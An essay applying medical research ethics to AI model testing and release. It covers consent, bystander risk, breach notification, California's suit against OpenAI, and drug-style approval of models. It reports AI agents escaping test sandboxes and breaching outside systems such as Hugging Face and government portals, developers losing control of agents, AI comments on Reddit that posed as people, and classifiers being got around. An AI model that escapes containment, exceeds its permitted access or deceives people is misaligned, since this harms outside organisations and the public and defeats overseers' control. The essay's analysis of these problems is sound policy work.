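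Cornell's ethics review board had decided that the project was outside its remit because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the Common Rule, and that the rule did not stop the researchers from using the data. The journal kept the paper but said that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out.

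The rule did not cover the company's data collection, and the university researchers used data that already existed. Each institution's reasoning was defensible, but the combined result was that nobody was responsible for the people in the experiment. An AI developer and its academic partners could divide their work in the same way.

Some critics called on the journal to retract the paper, according to Relias Media's *Special Report*. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and others replied that the risk was low enough for a review board to have approved the study without consent, and that harsh condemnation would lead companies to keep their experiments secret. The Common Rule lets a board waive consent only if the risk is minimal, the research would otherwise be impracticable, and the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare. Researchers must also inform participants afterwards where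 appropriate, and Facebook did not notify the users it had experimented on. It later admitted that it had gone about the study the wrong way.

### The University of Zurich's AI comments on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI to write comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They did not tell the users or the moderators. For some comments, one model guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts, and another model was given those guesses and wrote the comment. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent.

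*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that Reddit let the moderators release. In about 43% of them, the AI claimed a social, professional or personal identity. Accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The researchers said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on AI comments, and that they had checked every comment for harm. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the university's view that the study yielded important insights and posed minimal risks. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen.

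An ethics committee reviewed the plan beforehand and told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully, but its advice wasn't binding. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* adds that the researchers never sought approval for personalising the replies. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university also said the lead researcher had left before the experiment began, so responsibility lay with the researchers. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish, Reddit banned the accounts, and the committee promised stricter reviews.

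An American review board can reject a study under the Common Rule, which the Zurich committee couldn't do. But the Common Rule would not necessarily apply to someone who left a university and ran the same experiment privately.

Researchers can study AI persuasion with consent. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the researchers told participants that they were talking to an AI and that some information might be inaccurate. They corrected the false claims before participants in the conspiracy conditions left. This design can't measure how well a bot persuades people who think it is human, so consent rules out some questions, or at least the most direct way of answering them.

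### The moral argument for consent

A developer that is free of the Common Rule might still owe early users informed consent. The argument has three premises:

1. Releasing a new model to early users exposes them to risks that nobody can yet measure well.
2. The developer does this partly to learn from what happens.
3. People exposed to an uncertain risk for that reason are owed the chance to refuse after hearing about it.

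The premise that the risk is uncertain is the easiest to defend, since even a large preview with no serious events leaves a wide range of possible failure rates. The premise is weaker for a small update to a familiar model. The Common Rule calls a risk minimal if it is no greater than the risks of daily life, and chatbots are now part of daily life for many people.

The usual reply to the claim about learning is that early release is ordinary product testing. A restaurant learns from the customers who order a new dish, and nobody thinks they should sign a consent form. Medicine partly supports this reply, because a patient who takes an approved drug isn't a trial participant, even though regulators learn from reported side effects. So learning from users as a by-product can't be enough to make them research subjects. The claim is more plausible when a developer exposes people to a model at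 an early stage because it needs to learn something before going further. That describes the GPT-5.6 preview at least in part, but not Google's Fairwind programme, whose main purpose is to give defenders a head start.

Patients in a Phase III trial have to consent even though they may benefit, and some join because other treatments have failed. A benefit can make a risk worth taking, but it doesn't determine who should decide to take it. So the fact that early users benefit, often by getting a better model before anyone else, doesn't show that their consent is unnecessary.

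Users typically don't read terms of service, according to Fiske and Hauser's *Protecting human research participants in the age of big data*, which weakens developers' argument that these terms tell users what they need to know. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested this by asking 543 students to join a fictitious social network. They spent an average of 51 seconds on terms that should have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and 98% missed a clause that required them to hand over their first-born child. Terms of service also commonly limit a company's liability, whereas consent forms under the Common Rule can't ask participants to give up legal rights or release researchers from liability for negligence.

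Contract terms are a better defence when a developer previews a model with large organisations, whose lawyers may negotiate the contract and whose engineers may understand the risks better than most trial participants understand theirs. But the organisation signs for employees who may have no choice about using the model. The developer's own staff probably know more about the model than any other early users, but they could also find it hard to refuse to use it during internal deployment.

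### Why people object to experiments

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, published by Michelle Meyer and colleagues in 2019, reports 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps that prevent infections. Some participants read that the director printed the steps on doctors' badges, and others that he put them on posters. A third group read that he randomly assigned patients to one method or the other to find out which worked better.

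People tended to accept either method when the director imposed it on everyone, but were more likely to object to an experiment comparing the two. Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings, including the design of self-driving cars. It was just as strong among relevant professionals and people who knew more about science.

If people react to AI models in the same way, a developer that switches everyone to an untested version may face fewer complaints than one that first tries it on 1% of users and compares the results. The comparison exposes fewer people to the untested version and produces better evidence. A rule that required consent only for comparisons would give developers a reason to skip them.

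But the studies measure what people object to, not whether their objections are justified. Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn also found that people dislike a company's experiment no more than they dislike its worst version on its own. If this is right, much of the anger at Facebook and the Zurich researchers was about what they did to people, not about their doing it as an experiment. Many users would object to a company hiding their friends' happy posts, or to a bot pretending to be a rape victim, even with no experiment involved.

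This suggests asking for specific consent when a test could cause serious or lasting harm, or when users would be likely to object to what is being tested. The Common Rule has a similar exemption for "benign behavioral interventions", which must be brief, harmless, unlikely to have a lasting effect, and not something researchers expect participants to find offensive. Even then, adults must agree in advance to take part. Comparing two page layouts would easily count as benign, but comparing how warmly two models respond to a lonely user might not.

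A developer shouldn't be the only judge of which tests are harmless. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had no release test for flattery, so it would probably have classified its A/B test as harmless. Someone outside the product team would need to review the classification, as review boards do for universities.

### New technology as a social experiment

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel avoids the dispute over what counts as research by calling a technology experimental if people have too little experience with it to easily judge its benefits and risks. Introducing such a technology into society is a kind of experiment, whether or not anyone designed it as one.

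He draws 16 conditions for an acceptable experiment from the principles of medical ethics. Several are meant to control harm. There should be no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge, and those in charge should monitor the effects, expand the experiment gradually, and be able and willing to stop it. Others are that the people affected should be informed, be able to withdraw, and have some influence over the experiment. Vulnerable people should be left out or get extra protection, the risks and benefits should be shared fairly, and a democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment.

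Staged releases of hosted models do fairly well at expanding gradually and keeping the ability to stop. They do worse on influence and approval, because users have little say over what a preview tests and elected governments mostly have no formal power over it. Someone who pays for a chatbot can easily withdraw, but an employee whose company has built the model into its software would find that hard.

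Individual consent can't protect people who are affected by a technology but never use it. Van de Poel's call for collective approval addresses this gap, but a majority can approve a risk that falls mostly on a few, so he also includes conditions on fairness and the treatment of vulnerable people.

### What trial participants are told and what they understand

Under the Common Rule, a consent form must begin with a short account of the main reasons for and against taking part. It must also cover the study's purpose, length and procedures, the foreseeable risks and benefits, the alternatives, and how far the records will stay confidential. Participants must be told that they can leave at any time without penalty and, if the risk is more than minimal, whether they would receive compensation or treatment for an injury.

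Many clinical trial participants don't take in all the information they are given during informed consent. Nguyen Thanh Tam and colleagues combined 103 studies in *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (2015).

| What participants understood | Share |
|---|---|
| They could leave at any time | 76% |
| The study's purpose | 70% |
| The risks and side effects | 67% |
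| Some patients would receive a placebo | 53% |
| Chance would decide who got which treatment | 52% |

Only 55% of trial participants could name at least one risk. Nearly four in ten had some form of the therapeutic misconception, mistaking research for treatment designed for their own benefit. Early users of an AI model could make a similar mistake by assuming that a company wouldn't offer them a product unless it already knew it was safe.

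These figures compare well with the 98% of students who missed a clause about their first-born child, though the figures are sometimes given as a reason to give up on consent forms. A 2004 review by James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel found that the most effective way to improve understanding was for a member of the study team or a neutral educator to spend more time talking to each participant. An AI developer could do this with 50 partner companies but not with a million subscribers.

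### What to tell an early user

A useful notice would fit on one screen, link to the details, and avoid general warnings that AI can make mistakes. It would adapt the parts of a trial consent form to the model being tested.

| Consent form | Notice for an early AI user |
|---|---|
| Purpose and length | What the developer wants to learn, and when the preview ends |
| Experimental procedures | Which model and safeguards are new, and whether users will get different versions |
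| Foreseeable risks | Known failures and how often they occurred in tests, such as deleting files or acting without permission |
| Unforeseeable risks | Kinds of use the developer has barely tested, such as very long tasks |
| Alternatives | An older model with a longer record |
| Confidentiality | Who can read the conversations, and how long the developer keeps them |
| Compensation | Whether the developer pays for damage the model causes |
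| Right to withdraw | How to return to the older model without losing work |
| New findings | A promise to tell users about serious problems found during the preview |

The promise to tell users about new findings may be the most valuable, because a developer learns the most after the preview has started. People who used the model in its first week would want to know about a failure found a week later.

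Informed consent is harder to get for unannounced comparisons, because people who know that a model might flatter them will behave differently. The Common Rule offers a partial solution, since its exemption for benign interventions allows deception if participants agree beforehand that researchers may mislead them or leave them unaware of the study's purpose. A developer could similarly invite users to join a testing group, explain that it won't announce every test, and describe each test when it ends. Volunteers may differ from other users, so the results would be less representative. That seems acceptable for tests that affect people's moods or beliefs, while a general notice and an opt-out are probably enough for routine tests.

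### Children and people in distress

US rules for research on children generally require a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's agreement. They also tightly limit research that carries more than minimal risk and offers the child no direct benefit. The exemption for benign interventions applies only to adults.

An unannounced test across all of a chatbot's accounts can easily include children. Facebook's researchers reported only one entry condition, that people viewed the site in English, so teenagers may well have been in the experiment. OpenAI's terms require users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission if they are under 18, but a parent who allows a child to use ChatGPT hasn't agreed to experiments on the child. Developers could keep accounts that belong or seem to belong to minors out of previews and any test that affects emotional behaviour, much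 as drug trials usually start with adults.

People in distress are harder to identify and exclude. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so a test on a random 1% of them would have included around 12,000 such people in a week. Some may be unable to weigh a notice about an experimental model, and a change that slightly annoys most users could be dangerous for them.

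Koko is an online service where people support each other's mental health. In January 2023, its co-founder Rob Morris announced that it had used OpenAI's GPT-3 to help write messages to about 4,000 people. Users had rated these messages more highly than those written by people alone, but Koko withdrew the feature because the sympathy felt empty once people learned that a machine had helped. Critics accused the company of experimenting on vulnerable people without proper consent or ethical review. Morris replied that users had known about the feature.

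If developers leave distressed people out of every test, nobody will know how the model affects them when they use it after its general release. Trials that excluded pregnant women have left doctors with the same gap in knowledge. A developer could first have clinicians review the new model's replies to simulated conversations. It could then ask adults already in treatment to try the model with their therapist's knowledge, and check on them regularly before releasing it to everyone else.

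## Harm to people outside the test

Consent forms, entry rules and review boards protect the people inside a trial. That makes sense for most drugs, because a drug acts on the body of the person who takes it, so most of the risk falls on people who agreed to it. An AI model that carries out tasks on computers can harm people who have never used it, and in 2026 this happened while developers were still testing.

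### Bystanders in medical research

Medical treatments usually put only the patient at risk, but some can also harm other people. People who receive a live vaccine, such as the oral polio vaccine, can pass the weakened germ to others. Patients treated with radioactive iodine can expose the people they live with to radiation, and a nursing mother's medicine can reach her baby.

Studies of possible HIV cures carry a more serious risk. The usual drugs suppress the virus so well that patients can't transmit it, but researchers have to stop those drugs to find out whether a new treatment works. If the virus returns, the participant can infect a partner. *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), the summary of a workshop run by the US Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), reports at least two such infections of regular partners whom the researchers had already counselled. Because of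 this risk, one research centre in Thailand turns away volunteers whose sexual behaviour is risky, offers counselling to partners and can refer them for preventive medicine.

In infection studies, also called human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to study a disease or test a vaccine. An infection can spread beyond the volunteers, so their number doesn't limit the harm. If each infected person infects R others on average, and R is below 1, one escaped infection leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases, counting the first. That is two cases if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. If R is 1 or more, the formula gives no limit.

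Researchers therefore rely on isolation as well as small numbers. Strict biosafety procedures, and keeping volunteers in a clinic while they are contagious, can bring the risk to others close to zero, according to *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries*. If some risk remains, health authorities can look for the disease nearby and use genetic tests to see whether a case came from the study. Researchers can also reduce the risk through their choice of location. *Ethical issues surrounding controlled human infection challenge studies* describes malaria studies in cities without the mosquitoes that spread the disease.

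### What researchers owe to bystanders

The bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman began writing about this problem in 2005, after studying gene therapy trials, in which patients can shed the viruses that carry the new genes. He defines bystander risk as possible harm that results directly from research to identifiable people or groups other than the research subjects. An AI model that breaks into a hospital's computers during a test creates this kind of risk. The definition excludes harm from later use of the findings, such as a crime by someone who learned something from the published results.

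The Common Rule protects fetuses and, according to the OHRP workshop, breastfeeding infants, but it offers other bystanders little protection. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* explains that US rules set no specific limit on the risk a study can impose on non-participants and don't require their consent. Bioethicist Seema Shah summed up the result as "no one is on the hook" in UW Medicine's *Clinical trials' ethical liability*.

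Shah chaired a panel that advised the US National Institutes of Health on a proposal to infect volunteers with the Zika virus. Zika can cause severe birth defects, and nobody knew how long a volunteer could transmit it. The panel wanted the risk to bystanders to be near zero, which the researchers couldn't guarantee. It was also unclear whether the study would speed up a vaccine enough to justify the risk, according to The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. The study did not go ahead.

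Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues (2018) drew on their experience on the panel to propose, in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research*, that research funders look for two warning signs. One is a substantial risk to bystanders who can't protect themselves. The other is a disputed risk combined with a benefit to society that depends heavily on circumstances. A proposal with both would go to a small group drawn from a national list of scientists, ethicists, doctors and patient representatives, which would publish its opinion.

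Another member of the Zika panel, Holly Fernandez Lynch, later questioned the near-zero standard at the OHRP workshop. She argued that it would give bystanders more protection than people enrolled under a waiver of consent, who may face everyday risks. She also pointed to the law of negligence, which allows people to impose reasonable risks on others without asking. Some philosophers would accept even more risk to bystanders, because a trial uses its participants to gain knowledge but harms bystanders only as a side effect.

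Shah responds to the comparison with everyday risks by arguing that unusual risks are worse than familiar ones because people don't know how to guard against them. This argument applies fairly strongly to AI. Companies expect criminals to attack their computers, but until 2026 few had reason to expect hundreds of AI agents from another company's test to do so.

### Users, third parties and the public

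The people whom an AI model harms fall into three groups, and only the first resembles trial participants.

Users are the first group. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, killed himself after months of long conversations with ChatGPT, and his family sued OpenAI. *ChatGPT accused in the suicide of a young man* (News, 2025) reports their lawyer's claim that the chatbot offered to help him write a farewell letter. OpenAI blamed improper use, which its terms forbid. But a few months earlier it had acknowledged that the model's safety training could weaken in long conversations, so this was partly a known weakness in the product.

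Identifiable third parties are people whom someone could, in principle, have warned. On 10 February 2026, an attacker in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, killed eight people, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had closed the attacker's first ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but it did not tell the police. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026) reports that relatives, survivors, the provincial government and the school district have sued the company. The plaintiffs say two employees had seen a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

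OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police. It has asked a federal judge to dismiss all 41 suits, arguing that the conversations are protected speech and that it had no duty to warn anyone. In 1976, a California court ruled that psychotherapists must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient threatens, but OpenAI says neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist. It also says none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. If so, OpenAI could not have warned the victims, but it could still have alerted the police. On 17 December, the judge is due to consider OpenAI's request to move the case to Canada.

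The general public is the hardest group to protect. California alleges that OpenAI's agents were involved in an incident at RubyGems, a repository of code that programmers build into their own software. A serious breach of such a repository could affect people who have never heard of it or OpenAI. Even if the public isn't affected, organisations have to spend money protecting themselves from other companies' experiments, which is one of California's main complaints.

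### Models under test that reached outside systems

The best documented case is the breach at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that investigators recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI said that several models took part, mainly an internal research model with reduced safeguards. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that one of the others was GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released to the public on the day those actions began. A public release therefore doesn't end the risks of testing, because the developer may still test the same model without its usual protections.

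Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected to cybersecurity tests, and no other customer content. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI announced its role five days later, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General says OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face. If so, the victim notified the developer, the reverse of what happens in a trial.

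In June, OpenAI's models reached Australian government systems, including a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports California's allegation that the models accessed non-public data. The public learned of the incident only in September. OpenAI says it has notified affected organisations, but that doesn't establish when the Australian government found out.

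Anthropic had similar failures. According to Anadolu Agency, the company disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. If the organisations first heard about the breaches that day, the earliest victim may have gone about three months without knowing.

OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents when the state sued. A loss of control isn't necessarily an attack, and some of these incidents may have harmed nobody, but outsiders can't tell how many of the unreported ones affected another organisation.

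### Why a small number of users doesn't limit the harm

In these AI cases, the serious harm to outsiders came at the earliest stage, when a drug trial exposes the fewest people, and the number of users hardly mattered.

Suppose that one test run in 10,000 ends with the model reaching an outside system. A developer that does 100,000 runs before giving any customer access should expect ten such incidents. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without an incident, and each run would put outsiders at risk if the containment was weak.

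The rule also assumes that runs are independent, but about 700 agents worked together in the attack on Hugging Face. A developer that counted each agent as a separate test would have badly underestimated the chance of so many failing at once.

Developers also often remove safeguards in early tests to measure what a model can do. That is worth knowing, but testing without safeguards is like starting a Phase I trial at the highest dose. As in internal deployment, the harm depends mostly on which systems the model can reach, and also on how quickly someone notices and stops it.

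### Containment and notification

| Who bears the harm | Closest medical case | What they can do beforehand | Protection that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Trial participant | Decline, or return to an older model | Consent, monitoring, compensation |
| Identifiable third party | Partner of someone in an HIV cure study | Take precautions, if warned | Prompt notice, liability |
| Public at large | Neighbours of an infection study | Very little | Containment, public reports, a representative |

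Containment comes first because it is the only one of these protections that prevents the harm without requiring outsiders to act. OpenAI's ban on live internet access during frontier training resembles keeping infected volunteers in a clinic. But a sandbox can fail, so the response matters too. OpenAI had already tightened its security before the escape that led it to pause training in September. According to California, OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. An automatic stop would have removed most of that delay.

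Testers can't see how a model handles real websites if it has no internet access. Developers can simulate some websites, and should give live internet access only to models that have already behaved well in isolation. Someone outside the team should also inspect the sandbox before a test with reduced safeguards. Biosafety committees already do this for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, partly to protect people who have nothing to do with the research. A coalition of state attorneys general went further and demanded that OpenAI stop the testing that led to the breach until the company could show the testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

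The developer has to notify the affected organisation as well as a regulator. A regulator can look for patterns across companies, but only the organisation can change its passwords, check its records and tell its own customers. A useful rule would count the deadline from when the developer has good reason to suspect a breach, because a full investigation can take weeks. The first notice could give just the dates, the systems involved and a contact. The developer would also have to keep its logs, since the victim may see only part of what the model did.

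A developer can't notify anyone about an incident it hasn't detected. Infection researchers can use genetic typing to trace a case back to their study. Similarly, AI developers could mark their test agents' internet traffic so that outsiders could recognise and report it. An agent that escaped its controls might lose or remove the mark, so marking would help mostly with accidents.

### Liability and the California suit

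Liability gives developers a financial reason to take these precautions. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco, claiming that the company violated the Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about how safely it tested its models. The state also claims that the testing was a public nuisance, which under state law means a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people.

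The nuisance claim fits this kind of harm well, because the state doesn't have to rely on each affected company to sue. California argues that the potential harm to businesses, institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. The Zika panel made a similar comparison, but before anyone was infected.

The state wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, including monitoring and secure test environments, and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named companies, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court might count violations differently, such as by the number of people misled, but the court-ordered changes would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

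OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company had published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He also said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) has the fullest version of his reply. California says OpenAI has obstructed its investigation by refusing to give detailed information about the incidents. The allegations remain untested in court.

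Anthropic's disclosures support Pusateri's point that the problem isn't unique to OpenAI, but that doesn't mean a careful company couldn't have prevented it. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That description helps explain the company's later precautions, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. California says it had, because OpenAI's agents had been escaping and misusing other organisations' resources for weeks before the attack.

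### A representative for people who aren't users

Lawsuits come after the harm, and nobody can ask everyone with an internet connection for consent. HIV researchers face a smaller version of this consent problem because they can't identify all of a participant's future partners. They consult community advisory boards, which include people living with HIV and can also speak for partners.

An AI developer could set up a similar panel with people who run code repositories, hospital networks and government websites. The developer would have good reason to consult the panel when a test shows the first of Shah and colleagues' warning signs, a substantial risk to bystanders who can't protect themselves. A test of hacking ability with reduced safeguards would usually pose such a risk. The panel would ask which outside systems the model could reach if containment failed, and who would warn the people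 affected. It could advise against the test, and the developer would have to respond publicly.

At the OHRP workshop, the philosopher Daniel Hausman doubted that consultation always helps, because some communities have no shared interests and nobody with the authority to negotiate for them. The public affected by AI is an extreme example of such a community. Members of the panel could not consent on everyone's behalf, but they could notice a danger that the developer's staff had overlooked or had reasons to play down.

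The panel would need to see the plan early. James Lavery, who works on ethics in global health, warned at the same workshop that researchers often consult people only after they have settled the study plan and budget, when it is too late to change much. An AI developer would want to keep some details of a cybersecurity test secret, so the panel could review the plan in confidence and publish its opinion once the developer had fixed any weaknesses it found.

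## Approval for one use and models with many uses

A panel that reviews a planned test knows what the model will be used for. After general release, users decide how to use it, and the same model may fix code for one person and advise another about a rash. Drug regulators limit this problem by approving each drug for a particular use.

### What a drug approval covers

The FDA approves a drug for an indication, meaning a disease, a patient group and a way of using the drug. It also approves the label, which gives the indication, the dose, the main risks and the people who shouldn't take the drug. Hair loss and nausea may be acceptable side effects of a drug that shrinks a tumour but not of one that eases a headache, so a trial that supports one use may provide little evidence for another. Approval can also differ between patients with the same disease. The FDA removed its approval of the gene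 therapy Elevidys for Duchenne patients who couldn't walk but kept it for those who could.

Approval limits the uses a company can market a drug for, but doctors can still prescribe it off-label, for uses the approval doesn't cover. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) used a 2001 survey of US doctors to estimate how often this happened with 160 common drugs. About 21% of uses were off-label, and 73% of those, or roughly 15% of all uses, had little or no scientific support. For gabapentin, which the FDA had then approved only for epilepsy, the off-label share was 83%.

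In 2016, Tewodros Eguale and colleagues estimated from health records in Quebec that about 12% of prescriptions were off-label. This is lower than the earlier estimate, but the difference may come from the country and the method as much as the date. Patients had 12.5 recorded side effects per 10,000 months of treatment when they took a drug for an approved use, and 21.7 when they took it off-label without strong evidence. When strong evidence supported the off-label use, the risk was about the same as for approved uses, so the evidence for a use seems to matter more than its approval. Off-label use can also be the best option available, because many trials exclude children and a company has little reason to pay for a new trial of an old drug whose patent has expired.

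Doctors may prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, but drug companies may not directly promote those uses (Dartmouth, 2006). Warner-Lambert, which made gabapentin, pleaded guilty in 2004 to promoting it for unapproved uses, in a settlement worth $430 million. The ban gives companies a reason to run trials, since they can't advertise a new use without approval. They may still share sound studies of unapproved uses with doctors.

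The prescriber is the other check. A doctor knows the patient's history, chooses the dose, and may be sued for a careless choice. But doctors often don't know which uses are approved. In a national survey published in 2009, they correctly identified whether a drug was approved for a given use only about 55% of the time. Alexander, one of the researchers, said in UChicago Medicine's *Off-label use* that some off-label uses are well supported and many are not.

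### Is nearly all use of a model off-label?

A general-purpose model has no equivalent of a drug's indication, the use for which the drug is approved. Its developer's terms forbid some uses, such as making weapons, and allow the rest. The developer can advertise it for almost any use, and most people use it without a professional's involvement. Classifiers do some of a prescriber's work by judging individual requests, but they have access only to the conversation, not to a person's medical history or confirmation that a security tester has permission to attack a system.

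Nearly all use of these models is off-label in the sense that no regulator has approved it, but off-label drug use rests on more relevant evidence. A drug that doctors use off-label has already passed trials for another use, and much of what those trials found about dose and toxicity still applies, because a drug that harms the liver may do so whichever disease the doctor is treating. A model's good record at fixing code is very little evidence that its advice on chest pain is sound.

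The comparison is also too harsh, since most uses of a model don't need anyone's approval. Nobody needs a trial of wedding speeches.

Dietary supplements may be a closer match for AI models with many uses than off-label drugs are. A US company can sell a supplement without FDA approval as long as it doesn't claim the product treats a disease, and many packets carry a notice that it isn't intended to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent one. Chatbots often come with similar notices.

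A regulator could try to approve each sensitive use of a model separately. Suppose there are 500 such uses, from dosing questions to tenancy disputes, and the developer tests 3,000 cases of each. If the tests for a use found no serious errors, the rule of three would put its rate of serious errors below about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. At ten minutes a case, experts would need 250,000 hours to grade the answers, or about 125 years of full-time work for one person. A large developer could afford to do this at least once.

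But good answers to test cases don't show that people are better off. In *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, the report of a summit held by the medical journal *JAMA*, Angus, Khera and colleagues (2025) thought that testing one health tool across all its reasonable uses might take several randomised trials. They also cited a study that had to enrol more than 400,000 people to test whether a smartwatch could detect a single heart rhythm disorder. Proving benefit separately for each use isn't feasible for a model that people use for thousands of things.

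### Approving the deployment instead of the model

The other possible conclusion is that regulators should approve deployments, meaning the model together with its instructions, its interface, the data it can access and the people who use it. A hospital tool that drafts replies to patients' messages has a specific task and specific users, so its maker could write a label for it.

Angus and colleagues' account of how to evaluate such tools supports this view. They count the interface and staff training as part of the treatment, because a poor interface can make a good model useless. The setting also matters, since an alert for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, may work in an emergency department but fail on a ward.

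The FDA is considering something similar for medical devices that contain generative AI. Companies that make the underlying models could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about them. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing it would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device's sponsor would still have to show that the device was safe and effective. A lawyer quoted by the trade publication MedTech Dive compared the idea to the file that a maker of gel capsules can give the FDA without revealing its recipe to the drug company that uses the capsules.

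Approving deployments rather than models works best when the deployment is narrow. ChatGPT is also a deployment, and a regulator would still have to consider thousands of uses before approving it. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that even with a narrow product, the maker's limited knowledge of the underlying model can make it hard to tell whether the device itself caused an error.

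Some dangers also arise before deployment, and the breach at Hugging Face happened during testing. A model that can write working attack code also brings that ability to every product built on it unless something blocks it. Approving deployments is a reasonable way to find out whether a product helps people, but dangerous abilities also need controls on the model itself. For a few drugs, medicine already combines approval for specific uses with controls on the drug itself.

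### Restricted drugs and restricted models

For some risky drugs, the FDA requires a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, a safety programme that can limit who may prescribe, dispense or take the drug. The acne drug isotretinoin can cause severe birth defects, so doctors, pharmacies and patients must register with its programme, iPLEDGE. A patient who could become pregnant must generally use two forms of contraception, and needs a negative pregnancy test each month before the pharmacy can dispense up to 30 days' supply. These rules apply whether the doctor prescribes the drug for severe acne, the use on its label, or for a milder case.

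The iPLEDGE programme restricts isotretinoin because the drug can harm a fetus, whatever it is prescribed for, so the restriction mainly protects someone other than the patient. Such restrictions don't always achieve much. In 2011, Shin and colleagues used records from the health provider Kaiser Permanente to compare iPLEDGE with the looser programme it replaced. About 2.7 of every 1,000 courses of treatment exposed a fetus to the drug under iPLEDGE, compared with 3.1 before, a difference that could be due to chance.

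AI developers' access tiers also mainly protect outsiders. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5 to the public and the same model with fewer safeguards, called Mythos 5, only to chosen partners. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, with a wider safety margin than in any earlier launch, so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. It expected this to frustrate users.

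Ibuprofen is a rough drug equivalent. Americans can buy 200 mg tablets off the shelf but need a prescription for the stronger ones. They can still reach a prescription dose by taking four 200 mg tablets, just as a determined user can sometimes get around a model's classifiers. Fable 5 was suspended for this reason.

OpenAI's tiers come closer to having an indication, because the company's *Trusted Access for Cyber Overview* limits the programme to authorised defensive work on systems that customers own, operate or have explicit permission to test. NDTV reported in November that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber a Critical rating in cybersecurity and planned to extend it over the following weeks from selected customers to all approved customers of Daybreak Red, its most permissive tier. The company added identity checks, and The Vanguard USA reports that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when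 a request involves high-risk behaviour.

OpenAI also tested the model for the work it was about to allow. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber kept to its permitted targets 99.93% of the time in testing, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor. This is closer to clinical trial evidence for a specific use than most published AI results are, though the figures are OpenAI's own and a test can't include every kind of target.

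| Product | Who can get it | Permitted use | Who sets the restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotretinoin | Registered patients with a prescription | Severe acne, and other uses at the doctor's discretion | Manufacturers, with FDA approval |
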